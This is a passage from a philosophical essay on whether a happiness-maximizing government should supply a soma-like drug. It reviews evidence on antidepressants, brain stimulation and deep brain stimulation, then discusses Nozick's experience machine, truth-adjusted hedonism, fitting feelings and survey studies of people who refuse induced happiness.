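Long before anyone surveyed happiness, John Stuart Mill gave a reason to doubt that a drug like soma would work. His father had raised him to be a utilitarian reformer. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, realized he wouldn't, and fell into a depression that lasted months. He concluded in his *Autobiography* that people are happy only when they have "their minds fixed on some object other than their own happiness", such as an art or the good of others. He also thought that people stop being happy when they ask themselves whether they are.

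Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, named this the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and drew a milder conclusion from it. He thought the pursuit of pleasure could succeed, but only if the person pursuing it stopped thinking about that goal some of the time. Someone who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a tennis match will enjoy it less than someone who is trying to win.

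The paradox is good advice for individuals, but it isn't much of an obstacle to the World State. It concerns people who focus too much on their own happiness, and in Huxley's novel the Controllers look after everyone else's happiness for them, leaving a Delta on the golf course to think about golf. A drug's effect may not depend on attention at all, just as an anaesthetic works whether or not the patient is thinking about pain. Sidgwick's advice is also meant to maximize pleasure, so a happiness maximizer could follow it by giving its citizens absorbing hobbies and never mentioning happiness to them.

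Mill's observation suggests that people get much of their happiness from things they care about for reasons other than happiness. A drug that made them stop caring would remove that source and have to make up for the loss. Whether any drug can do that depends on how drugs affect the brain.

### What existing mood drugs do

Antidepressants are the obvious place to start because they are widely used and well studied. In *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018) combined 522 trials with 116,477 patients and found that all 21 drugs beat placebo, with an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. If depression scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on a drug ended up better off than about 62% of the patients on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect.

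They also counted the patients whose depression scores fell by at least half. If 40% of patients on placebo improve that much, the results imply that about 48% would on reboxetine, the least effective drug, and 59% on amitriptyline, the most effective. The typical trial lasted only eight weeks, and drug companies paid for 78% of the trials. Patients also varied a good deal in how much they benefited. In trials that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 1979 and 2016, roughly 15% of patients got a large benefit that a placebo would not have given them.

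Wadoo, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?*, point out that effects of this size are common in medicine, including among drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. That is a fair defence of antidepressants as treatments, since a doctor can reasonably prescribe a drug that helps somewhat more patients than a placebo does. But a government that planned to rely on a drug like soma instead of social reform would need a far larger effect.

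Longer studies haven't found anything of that kind. *Widely used antidepressant outperformed by 3 other drugs in major study* (McGreal, November 2026) reports on research with about 30,000 people in which three drugs were better than fluoxetine (Prozac) at helping patients recover and stay well. *Long-Term Antidepressant Study Finds Differences in Sustained Treatment Response* (Shroff, 2026) identifies the three as escitalopram, duloxetine and agomelatine. Prozac, Layard's example of a drug that lets people feel themselves, is therefore one of the weaker antidepressants. Cipriani and colleagues had also found it among the least effective when trials compared drugs directly.

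Existing drugs also fail Brittan's requirement of no side effects. Scimex's *With different antidepressants comes vastly different impacts on the body* summarizes a review in *The Lancet* of 30 antidepressants and more than 58,000 people. Over about eight weeks, the average weight change ranged from a loss on agomelatine to a gain of about 2 kg on maprotiline. The researchers stress that the findings shouldn't put patients off drugs they need. Someone recovering from severe depression may gladly accept a little extra weight, but a person who was fine beforehand has less reason to.

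Soma is for everyone, so results from people who aren't depressed matter more. There are fewer of these results, and they are discouraging. In 2009 the psychiatrist Dimitris Repantis and colleagues reviewed trials of newer antidepressants in healthy volunteers and found no consistent evidence that the drugs enhanced them. In a 2023 study, Christelle Langley and colleagues gave 66 healthy volunteers either escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. The volunteers then had to learn by trial and error which of two options usually paid off, and to notice when the better option changed. Those on escitalopram responded less to the feedback.

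The researchers thought this might help explain emotional blunting, a common complaint among patients on antidepressants, who say they no longer feel very bad or very good. In a survey of 669 patients that Guy Goodwin and colleagues published in 2017, 46% reported some blunting. Patients with more remaining depression also reported more blunting, so the illness may cause part of the effect. But a drug that dulled rewards along with distress would be a poor choice for a happiness maximizer, though it might suit Mond because it could keep the population calm.

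Huxley looked for a real soma and, as Brittan recalls, ended up recommending mescaline. Researchers are now testing other psychedelics, usually combined with psychotherapy, as treatments for depression. These trials are hard to interpret because patients can generally tell whether they have had the drug, and knowing may raise their hopes. HealthDay's *Psychedelic-assisted therapy no more effective than antidepressants* (2026) describes a review that dealt with this by comparing the psychedelic trials with trials of ordinary antidepressants in which the patients also knew what they were taking. The review found that the psychedelic treatments worked no better than the antidepressants.

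Other drugs produce intense pleasure, but it tends to fade with repeated use. In 1974, the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit suggested that this happens because the brain responds to a strong pleasure with an opposing process, which grows with repetition and outlasts the drug. The first doses of heroin bring a rush and then a mild low. After months of use, the rush is weaker, the low is much worse, and the user needs the drug to feel normal. A 1997 study by Nora Volkow and colleagues was consistent with this explanation. When given the stimulant methylphenidate, people who had recently stopped using cocaine released less dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and reported a weaker high than people who had never been addicted.

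Tolerance is a serious problem for any plan to keep a population euphoric with repeated doses, but some other treatment might still keep people cheerful. The brains of Walker's naturally cheerful people don't seem to cancel out their good mood, so a high average mood is probably sustainable. No existing drug reliably gives an ordinary healthy person such a temperament, and the trials give little sign that one is close.

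### Electrodes, wanting and liking

Electrical stimulation can act on a small region of the brain within seconds, and some of the results look like overwhelming pleasure. Following Olds and Milner, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy found in 1965 that a rat's craving for stimulation could be fatal. They gave rats an hour a day in which to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept choosing stimulation until they starved.

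Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, tried something similar on people. In the early 1970s he gave a button to a young man known as patient B-19, as part of an indefensible attempt to change the man's sexual orientation. B-19 pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported that B-19 had been close to overwhelming euphoria.

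Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells an even more disturbing case that Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported in the journal *Pain* in 1986. Surgeons had put an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and turned it up nearly to full power. Over the next two years she spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband and children, and often neglected to wash. She repeatedly triggered an irregular heartbeat and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. According to the original report, she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device and then demanded it back.

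The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach think it is often a mistake to conclude that the stimulation felt wonderful, because the brain has partly separate systems for wanting something and for liking it. Berridge measures liking in rats by their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop wanting food and will starve in front of it, but they still like sugar and lick their lips as usual when an experimenter puts it in their mouths.

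Electrodes can make an animal want something more without making it enjoy it more. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats in a part of the hypothalamus where the current made them eat greedily. The rats didn't lick their lips more, as they should have if the current had made food taste better, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust. Some Parkinson's patients who take drugs that raise dopamine activity develop compulsions to gamble or shop, and they may not enjoy these activities at all.

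Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that pressing the button gave B-19 much pleasure. It made him sexually aroused and eager to press again, but he is recorded as saying surprisingly little about how good it felt. Heath, who was there, thought otherwise, and the matter cannot be settled now. The woman with the thalamic electrode is probably a better example for their view. She begged her family to take the device away, and wanting the stimulation more than she enjoyed it would explain this at least as well as addiction to something wonderful would.

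Heavy use is therefore poor evidence of happiness. Smart stipulated that his electrode operator enjoys himself, but a real government would have to find out whether its citizens did. If it judged by how eagerly they pressed the button, it could create a nation of addicts who were not enjoying themselves.

But Berridge and colleagues have also found small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain where opioid-like chemicals make rats lick their lips more in response to sugar, so they seem to like it more. The distinction between liking and wanting explains why crude stimulation could fail, but a more precise method aimed at liking might still succeed.

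### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

Deep brain stimulation sends current from an implanted battery to electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for severe psychiatric illness. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen about a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety out of 10.

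| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 | Little change |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | Some improvement |
| 4 volts | 10 | None | He smiled broadly and compared it to being high on drugs |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 | His ecstasy felt almost out of control |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level of both. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to raise the voltage because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that moods should be able to rise and fall so that good events could feel good. The patient gave in, came to a few checkups at most, and then dropped out of contact, and Frank wonders whether he found a doctor who would agree to a higher setting.

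At 4 volts, this man came about as close to the effect of a real soma as anyone on record. He was completely happy and free of anxiety, and apparently could still hold a conversation. But the test was brief, he rated his own mood, and nobody knows how he would have felt after a month. One more volt also brought most of the anxiety back. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient with Parkinson's disease whose mood rose under stimulation, an effect that can develop into mania.

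Synofzik and two colleagues, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discussed the case in "How Happy Is Too Happy?" and argued that doctors have no duty to go beyond a therapeutic setting on request, since patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker either. Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. That is mostly right about how a setting feels at the moment, but less convincing about how a person will behave at that setting, since people in a manic state often feel great while they spend their savings.

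The three objected to using electrodes to make people happier because nobody had shown it would benefit them, it could do serious harm, and it was expensive. They didn't think it was inherently wrong. Frank puts the price at about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care, and the battery has to be replaced every three to five years. At those prices, giving the implant to everyone in a country of 60 million would cost between $4.2 trillion and $7.2 trillion.

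Specialists also disagree about whether stimulation makes people happy or only less ill. Helen Mayberg, an American neurologist, pioneered its use for depression with the surgeon Andres Lozano. During her first operation, in 2003, the patient suddenly felt a great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring, but the feeling vanished as soon as the current stopped. Mayberg says that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She tells of one woman, formerly a heavy drinker, who went home after the operation and did nothing but wait to feel intoxicated until Mayberg explained that there was nothing to wait for. Mill similarly held that people find happiness by aiming at something else.

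Schlaepfer, who stimulates the reward system directly, thinks depression is fundamentally an inability to feel pleasure. He says that when he applies too much current to his preferred target, a bundle of fibres in the forebrain, patients at worst feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. The clinical results so far are modest. In early studies without a control group, around half the patients improved substantially, including 12 of 20 with electrodes in Mayberg's target and 5 of 10 with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. But in 2017 Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published a larger randomized trial at Mayberg's target, which found almost no difference after six months between patients whose devices were on and those whose devices were off.

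### If the technology improved

On present evidence, Brittan is right that nobody has invented soma. Antidepressants help many depressed people moderately and do little for healthy ones, euphoric drugs lose their effect with repeated use, and electrodes require brain surgery. A government that wanted happier citizens would do much better by reducing corruption and treating mental illness than by giving everyone tablets. Premise 2 is therefore false of any government that exists today.

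Premise 2 could still become true without a perfect drug, because it only compares engineered contentment with whatever else the government could do. Denmark's average happiness is already 8.4, so a drug could add little, and even small side effects might outweigh the gain. In a country with an average of 4, an incompetent government and no money, a drug with noticeable side effects might be the best option. A happiness maximizer would accept the side effects if total happiness were still higher.

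If soma fails only because of tolerance, weight gain and a narrow margin between joy and mania, scientists can work on those problems, and a government that cares only about happiness should fund the research generously. Someone who thinks something is wrong with a contented, drugged population would hardly welcome that research, but the practical reply that such a population would not be the happiest gives them no reason to oppose it.

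It also does not address the strongest version of the objection, which stipulates that the drug works. Defenders can fairly say that such a drug is remote and that intuitions about it are unreliable. But Synofzik's patient asked for a slightly higher setting on a machine that already existed, and the doctors' reasons for refusing all concerned missing evidence, risk and cost. Suppose that in twenty years there is enough evidence, the risk is negligible and the implant costs as much as a pair of glasses. Brittan says he would have to think again. Anyone who would still refuse needs an objection to the happiness itself, to how people get it, or to the authority that supplies it.

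## The view that happiness should respond to how things really are

One reason to refuse even a flawless drug is that happiness ought to be about something. A man's delight in his marriage seems worth having only if the marriage is actually going well, and a tablet that delights him just as much whatever his wife thinks of him seems a poor substitute. People who think this reject the part of premise 1 that equates what is good for people with how they feel. Most of them start their argument from Robert Nozick's experience machine.

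### Nozick's machines

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. The passage is four paragraphs long and ends with a point about the treatment of animals. In *What We Learn from the Experience Machine* (2011), Feldman compares it to a Rorschach test because readers have found such different arguments in it.

In Nozick's thought experiment, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You plug in for life, but every two years you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. Inside, you don't know that you are in a tank. Nozick then removes some bad reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help them. He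 sets aside the question of who will service the machines, and he treats a few moments of distress beforehand as trivial next to a lifetime of bliss. In a later version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device keeps life uncertain.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine, even though it would give us any experience we wanted. First, people want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. Nozick therefore calls plugging in a kind of suicide. Third, many people want contact with something deeper than a world made by other people.

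Nozick's remark about the blob is the least convincing. A kind woman doesn't stop being kind when she falls asleep. If she thought, in the tank, that a child was drowning and decided to jump in, she would seem to be showing real courage. Nozick could reply that she decides nothing, because the machine only plays her the experience of deciding. But that objection applies only to a machine without choices, and an engineer could presumably build one with them. The wish for a deeper reality is less widely shared, but Nozick thinks it explains why people quarrel so bitterly about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way of reaching it.

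Nozick then adds two more machines to supply what the experience machine leaves out. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, as long as you remained yourself. A result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. Suppose a woman wants to rid her country of malaria. The transformation machine makes her clever and patient, the result machine gets rid of the malaria, and the experience machine makes her feel that she has spent thirty years on absorbing research. The disease is gone and she has the right character, but she hasn't done the work herself. Nozick is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us", and he suggests that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

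### Does refusing the machine refute hedonism?

The argument against mental state theories runs as follows:

1. If a mental state theory is true, a life that is better from the inside is better for the person who lives it.
2. The machine could give someone a life that is better from the inside than the real life she would otherwise have.
3. So if a mental state theory is true, she would be better off in the machine.
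4. But she would not be better off in the machine.
5. So no mental state theory is true.

The evidence for step 4 is that most people say they would refuse, although the proportion in experiments depends heavily on the wording. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, thinks this evidence relies on an ambiguity in the word "matters". Whether it rains today may matter to you, in the sense that you have hopes about the weather, even if dry weather isn't part of what makes your life go well. Similarly, reality can matter to people without being good for them.

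Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies put a chemical in cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave the next cigarette for its own sake. Smokers get no pleasure from smoking, neglect everything else, and turn down a cure. Smoking does them no good, even though they want to do it.

The smokers are a good counterexample to the claim that wanting something proves it valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that this version of the argument is invalid, and prefers one in which the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that reality is valuable. Similarly, Nozick wrote in *The Examined Life* (1989) that people want a connection with reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if they didn't want it. The smokers don't threaten the best-explanation version, because the chemical fully explains their craving, so Silverstein needs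 an equally good explanation of the desire for reality.

He takes a fairly good one from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. People come to want for its own sake whatever has regularly made them happy. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and end up wanting to do it even in the weeks when she doesn't. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so people learn to want the truth. They also learn not to chase happiness directly, since, as Sidgwick observed, that tends to fail. In the machine, chasing happiness works and illusion causes no suffering, so people are misled there by habits that serve them well everywhere else.

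This explains how people could recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true. But Silverstein also argues that if all our desires grow out of happiness, then happiness is probably the only thing that is good for us. That doesn't follow. A father may start by enjoying his baby daughter's company and come to care about her for her own sake. If she later turned against him, he would lose more than enjoyment, even though his care for her began with it.

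The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein relies on psychological hedonism, the theory that people pursue only pleasure, and that those who refuse the machine are counterexamples to it. This is a little unfair, because he claims that pleasure shapes desires, which is compatible with people wanting things other than pleasure. But he also concedes that pleasure may not be the only source of desires, and the desire for reality could have another source.

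The British philosopher Roger Crisp, one of the few recent defenders of hedonism, suggests that evolution explains why people value accomplishment and honesty. On his account, hunter-gatherers who brought back more food got a larger share and higher status, and valuing honesty protected them from deception. Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, replies that evolution explains the appeal of pleasure just as well, since early humans who enjoyed food and sex left more descendants. Without something like Rawlette's claim that people feel the goodness of pleasure directly, Crisp's argument discredits pleasure as well as accomplishment and honesty.

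Another of Silverstein's suggestions is harder to answer. A life can be good for the person living it and still be ugly or a waste of human abilities, and people who refuse the machine may be reacting to the ugliness or the waste rather than judging that the person in the tank is badly off. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better, but Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate these judgments so neatly. If Silverstein is right, hedonism could still be correct as a theory of wellbeing. Premise 1 would still be doubtful, because a government that made its citizens well off by making their lives ugly and wasteful might still be doing something wrong.

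People also turn down offers that involve no illusion. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, imagines someone who could live a very happy and productive life, and make other people happier too, but only by moving away for good and giving up all contact with everyone they love. He expects most people to say no, and concludes that refusing the machine poses no special problem for mental state theories.

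In *The Examined Life*, Nozick asks what we would wish for our children. He describes a son who grows up to be a happy artist. The son never finds out that his critics and friends only pretend to admire his work and snicker behind his back, that his wife is unfaithful, and that his children detest him. Few parents would think he had a wonderful life. Unlike objections to the experience machine, their judgment can't be explained by worries about faulty technology or abandoning other people.

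Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, put the objection to his own view in a similar form, comparing two lives that feel exactly alike. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and finds love, while in the other a machine supplies the same experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such comparisons are weak because nobody can be completely certain that hedonism is true. Even someone who is 99% sure of it should choose the real life when it is just as pleasant, in case reality is worth something after all. The same applies to the deceived artist. These examples suggest that reality has some value, but we can only learn how much from choices where people must give up pleasure for it.

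In the blog post *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp argues that the experience machine has been a distraction. He imagines one that puts everybody into the same virtual world, where they make their own choices, form friendships, and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning, skill and nerve as the real one. He doubts that the difference between the virtual world and the real one matters to wellbeing at all. Nozick had also considered a shared illusion, and found it less objectionable than a private one but still objectionable.

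Crisp seems right about a good deal of this. The friendships in his virtual world are between real people, and a climber who knows that the mountain is virtual isn't deceived. But if the climbers think they are in Tanzania, their position is more like the artist's. Much of what is wrong with Nozick's tank, then, is that its occupant is passive, alone and mistaken. Someone on soma need not be mistaken, so soma is a harder case.

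### Adjusting pleasure for truth

The American philosopher Fred Feldman proposed a way for truth to affect wellbeing while keeping pleasure central. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), he distinguishes sensory pleasure, such as the warmth of a bath, from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. He thinks attitudinal pleasure is what makes a life good. One version of his theory, truth-adjusted hedonism, gives more weight to pleasure in something true than to equal pleasure in something false. If false pleasures counted for a tenth, for example, and the deceived artist got 50 units of pleasure from believing his wife is faithful, that would add only 5 to his wellbeing. The same pleasure would add the full 50 for a man whose wife really is faithful.

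Whether this is still hedonism depends partly on how the word is defined. Crisp defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, which would exclude Feldman's version, but he also says that nothing stops a hedonist from valuing "pleasure in the real world" instead. Pleasure is still necessary on Feldman's account, since a truthful life without any would score zero for wellbeing. But truth-adjusted hedonism is not a mental state theory, because two people whose lives feel exactly the same can have different levels of wellbeing.

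Feldman's view handles the experience machine fairly well but soma badly. After four tablets, Bernard is pleased about how he feels. He really does feel that way, so he is taking pleasure in a fact, and Feldman's view gives no reason to discount it.

Feldman also described a version in which pleasure counts for more when its object deserves it. Fanciullo (2020) presents a similar theory called objective hedonism, in which the objective worth of what people enjoy affects how much good the enjoyment does them. A chemical glow is presumably worth less than a friendship, so defenders of this version can object to soma. But they have to say which things are worth enjoying, and they can't work that out from pleasure alone.

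Kraut (2024) offers an alternative with the opposite strengths. He holds that wellbeing depends only on experience, but that intellectual exploration, feelings of love and a sense of accomplishment count as well as pleasure. A lifetime of soma would contain few of these other experiences, so Kraut can call it impoverished. But the experience machine could supply them all, so he must either find another objection to life in the machine or accept it.

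### Fitting and unfitting feelings

Suppose a man's daughter dies. He knows that she is dead, takes a tablet that he knows will cheer him up, and goes to the cinema in excellent spirits. All his beliefs are true, but his mood doesn't respond to her death. The World State conditions people to feel this way about death from early childhood. From the age of eighteen months, children spend two mornings a week in a hospital for the dying, where they find the best toys and get chocolate cream on days when somebody dies. The conditioning changes how they feel about death without misinforming them about it.

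In both cases the feeling doesn't suit the facts. Fittingness requires that the real facts of a person's life warrant their happiness. Fear is fitting when there is danger, and gratitude when someone has done you a kindness. Whether a feeling is fitting doesn't depend on whether it is useful. Feeling calm in front of a tiger may help you photograph it, but the calm isn't fitting because the tiger is dangerous.

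Nozick ends his 1989 discussion by saying that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and then want to respond to it with happiness. They also want other fitting feelings, including being moved by tragedy, which Mond's citizens have given up.

He first considers the shape of a life. Most people would rather have a life that gets steadily happier than one that gets steadily less happy, even if the total happiness is the same, and he thinks they would give up a little happiness to have the life that improves. The World State could easily satisfy this preference alone by raising everyone's dose of soma a little every year. If that seems to miss the point, it is probably because the rising happiness was supposed to reflect improvements in the person's life.

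*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, applies the idea to real drugs in a chapter called "Happy Souls". It describes a young man at a party who takes Ecstasy and proposes marriage to a woman he has just met. His feeling might be indistinguishable from real love, but he knows nothing about her and the drug would have made him love anyone, so she would be unwise to accept. The report contrasts him with Sally, a timid and desperate woman of forty-one who had been stuck in the same job for eighteen years when the psychiatrist Peter Kramer treated her with Prozac. On the drug she negotiated a promotion, started going out with men, and married one of them. The Council doesn't think her happiness is fake, because she is happy about her husband and her work, and the drug only enabled her to find them.

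The Council holds that feelings should suit the facts, and also that they should move people to act well. Shame leads people to behave better, and anxiety before an important meeting leads them to prepare. A hedonist can accept the point about action. If discontent is useful, a sensible happiness maximizer will leave people some of it, though they will need less in a state that takes care of everything. The two sides disagree about feelings that accomplish nothing. The Council writes that "nothing hurts only if nothing matters." St Augustine was embarrassed by his grief at his mother's death and tried to suppress it, and the Council argues that easing it with a drug might have given her less significance than she deserved.

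Lawler (2004) reads the chapter mainly as a warning about a super-Prozac that would leave people content in the present and unmoved by love, shame or grief. He also finds in it the lesson that intense happiness is inseparable from intense misery. As a psychological claim, that is too strong, because the naturally cheerful people whom Walker wants to imitate fall in love and have friends, apparently without intense misery.

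The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) makes the argument more precise in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*. He distinguishes hedonic reasons, or reasons to make people feel better, from affective reasons, or reasons to feel one way or another about something. A dying woman may have reason to feel satisfied with her life, or to regret it, even though neither feeling can change anything she does. The two kinds of reason conflict in grief. Grief hurts, so there is a hedonic reason to get rid of it, but few people think it would be right to take a nice holiday that prevented them from grieving for someone they loved. Kahane concludes that affective reasons generally take priority, although we still comfort the bereaved because they are in pain.

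Kahane draws two possible objections to mood drugs from this. The drugs may make people feel good when they have reason to feel bad. And even when someone's life is going well, she may be happy because of the drug and not because her life is going well. Kahane compares this second case to taking a pill that makes you believe in evolution. The belief would be true, but it wouldn't be based on the evidence.

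Even so, Kahane mostly favours the drugs. Believing in evolution because of a pill may be better than not believing in it, and the same may be true of happiness. A drug might also help people notice what is good in their lives, as Prozac seems to have helped Sally. And our feelings are not naturally very responsive to how things are. Even a lottery win or a bereavement seldom shifts a person's mood from its set-point for long, though Kahane notes that people don't get used to some things, such as constant noise and physical pain. He also thinks people should generally look on the bright side, because the good matters more than the bad to how we should feel.

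Kahane gives little support for this last claim, and he admits that nobody admires a person who beams while a relative is dying. His point about nature is stronger, but it supports only some drugs. Someone with poor eyesight benefits from glasses, but not from a photograph of a pleasant view stuck to the lenses. A drug that corrects a mood too low for someone's circumstances is like the glasses, while soma, which lifts mood whatever the circumstances, is like the photograph.

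Pearce proposes raising the whole range of moods, so that a father at his daughter's funeral would feel much worse than usual but still better than almost anyone does today. Most people would probably say that grief has to hurt to be fitting, not just be less pleasant than other feelings.

### What a government should do if only fitting happiness counts

Fittingness gives a government a reason to refuse soma only if unfitting happiness is worth less to the person who has it. Kahane leaves that question open. The father at the cinema may be responding unreasonably but be no worse off for it. If so, a government that cared only about wellbeing could leave him to enjoy the film. The writer Julian Sanchez quotes a blogger who similarly argues that public policy should maximize wellbeing, not supply what it would be rational for people to pursue. Sanchez has also suggested that a god who loved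 people might give them false beliefs to make them happy. Nozick would answer that a real connection with the world is part of living well, so such a god would give people less than they suppose.

If he is right, a government should mostly try to give people something to be happy about. Two people might each rate their lives at 4 out of 10. One has a loving family and interesting work but is too depressed to enjoy them. The other has just lost his job and his house. The first needs treatment, and the second needs a job and somewhere to live. A government can't distinguish them from their survey ratings alone, and if a tablet raises both ratings to 7, the survey will record the same gain for each.

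The President's Council on Bioethics would limit mood drugs to medical use. But Kahane argues that judging someone to be depressed and in need of treatment already involves judging that their unhappiness is out of proportion to their circumstances, so doctors can't decide who needs treatment by biology alone. Kahane also points out that if feelings ought to fit the circumstances, some people have a reason to take a drug that makes them sadder. A government that valued fitting feelings of every kind might give such a drug to mourners at funerals. This is a good reason for governments to aim only at increasing fitting happiness, which would give them no use for the drug.

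The view is least attractive when nothing can improve a person's circumstances. Take an old woman with a painful, incurable illness who has outlived her husband and all her children. A drug could make her last year happy. If only fitting happiness counts, and she has little to be happy about, that happiness is worth almost nothing, and the government has hardly any reason to give her the drug. It is hard to believe that anyone should refuse it to her on those grounds.

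There are several ways to avoid refusing her. One is to apply the condition to happiness but not to relief, so that ending her misery counts in full however it is done. Kahane suggests that mental suffering may be so bad that affective reasons lose their priority, as when people keep terrible news from someone who is already very unhappy. He also thinks that even the bereaved have some reason to dwell on good memories, and a drug might help her do that.

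Another way is to discount unfitting happiness without ignoring it. Suppose it counts for half. If the best that care and company can do is bring her to 2 on some scale of happiness, and the drug would bring her to 8, the drug's 8 counts as 4 and she should have it. If better care could bring her to 5, the government should provide the care instead. This seems sensible, since it allows soma as a last resort but usually rules it out as a substitute for helping people. But the size of the discount is a guess, and if care could bring her only to 3, she should still get the drug.

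A government that accepted this rule would also have a motive to decide that circumstances can't be improved, because soma costs less than housing and nurses. If Mond had to justify giving soma to the Epsilons, he would no doubt say that nothing else could be done for them, even though he has shelved labour-saving inventions.

On this view, a World State without castes, cruelty or drudgery is harder to criticize. Its citizens are happy about their friends, comfort and leisure, which seems fitting. A critic has to say that a world without *Othello* or serious science is something to be unhappy about, and defending that claim takes an objective list of what is worth having. Conditioning is even harder to criticize in this way. The Delta's golf is real, and as long as it is good, his enjoyment is fitting even though somebody else decided he would like it.

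## What surveys and experiments show about refusing induced happiness

Nozick assumed that most readers would refuse his machine, and philosophers mostly took this for granted until about 2010, when a few started running surveys. He was right that most people refuse. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, gave Nozick's 1974 passage to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) chose reality.

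Their reasons support Nozick less. About a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might not deliver the bliss it promised. About 9% thought coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers attributed another 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, because these students found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects to this category, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's grounds for refusing.

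Weijers admits that the reasons people write down may not be the real ones, because people often invent a justification for a gut reaction. Experimenters have therefore mostly varied the details of the story to see which ones change people's answers.

### Would people who are already connected leave?

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing Nozick's thought experiment by asking people whether they would get off an experience machine if they were already on one. If people refuse Nozick's machine because reality matters more to them than extra pleasure, they should also give up that pleasure to return to reality. If they prefer whichever life they already have, the refusal may reflect status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is the current one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call this kind of check a reversal test.

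De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine being told that someone had plugged their brains into an experience machine by mistake and that their whole lives so far had been a computer program. They could return to reality, or stay and forget they had ever been told. About 24 students read each version of the scenario. In the machine, 87% chose to stay when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, half when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 59% when told only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew.

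The prison version, like Layard and De Neve's rat-infested cell, shows only that people don't value reality above everything else. The Monaco result is more surprising, because life there would be both real and luxurious, yet half the students turned it down. That is hard to explain if they cared above all about reality. It is also hard to explain if they cared only about pleasure, unless they doubted that they would enjoy Monaco. With only 24 students, the true proportion could easily be anywhere between 31% and 69%.

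Status quo bias would explain the result, and psychologists have also found it in everyday settings. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) collects examples. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. In a study of electricity customers, one group had a reliable, expensive service and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the package the researchers labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted the other group's. People seem to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, so the machine might have to be much better than real life for them to switch.

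But a reversal test can reveal a bias without showing which answer it distorts. The status quo is reality in Nozick's story and the machine in de Brigard's. The students who chose to stay in the machine may have been just as biased as those who refused to enter it, so their answers don't show what people would choose without the bias.

De Brigard still thinks the refusal is poor evidence that people value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he suggests risk aversion as another possible cause and points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. Second Life is not a close parallel, because its users know they are in a virtual world and meet other real people there.

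### Choosing for a stranger

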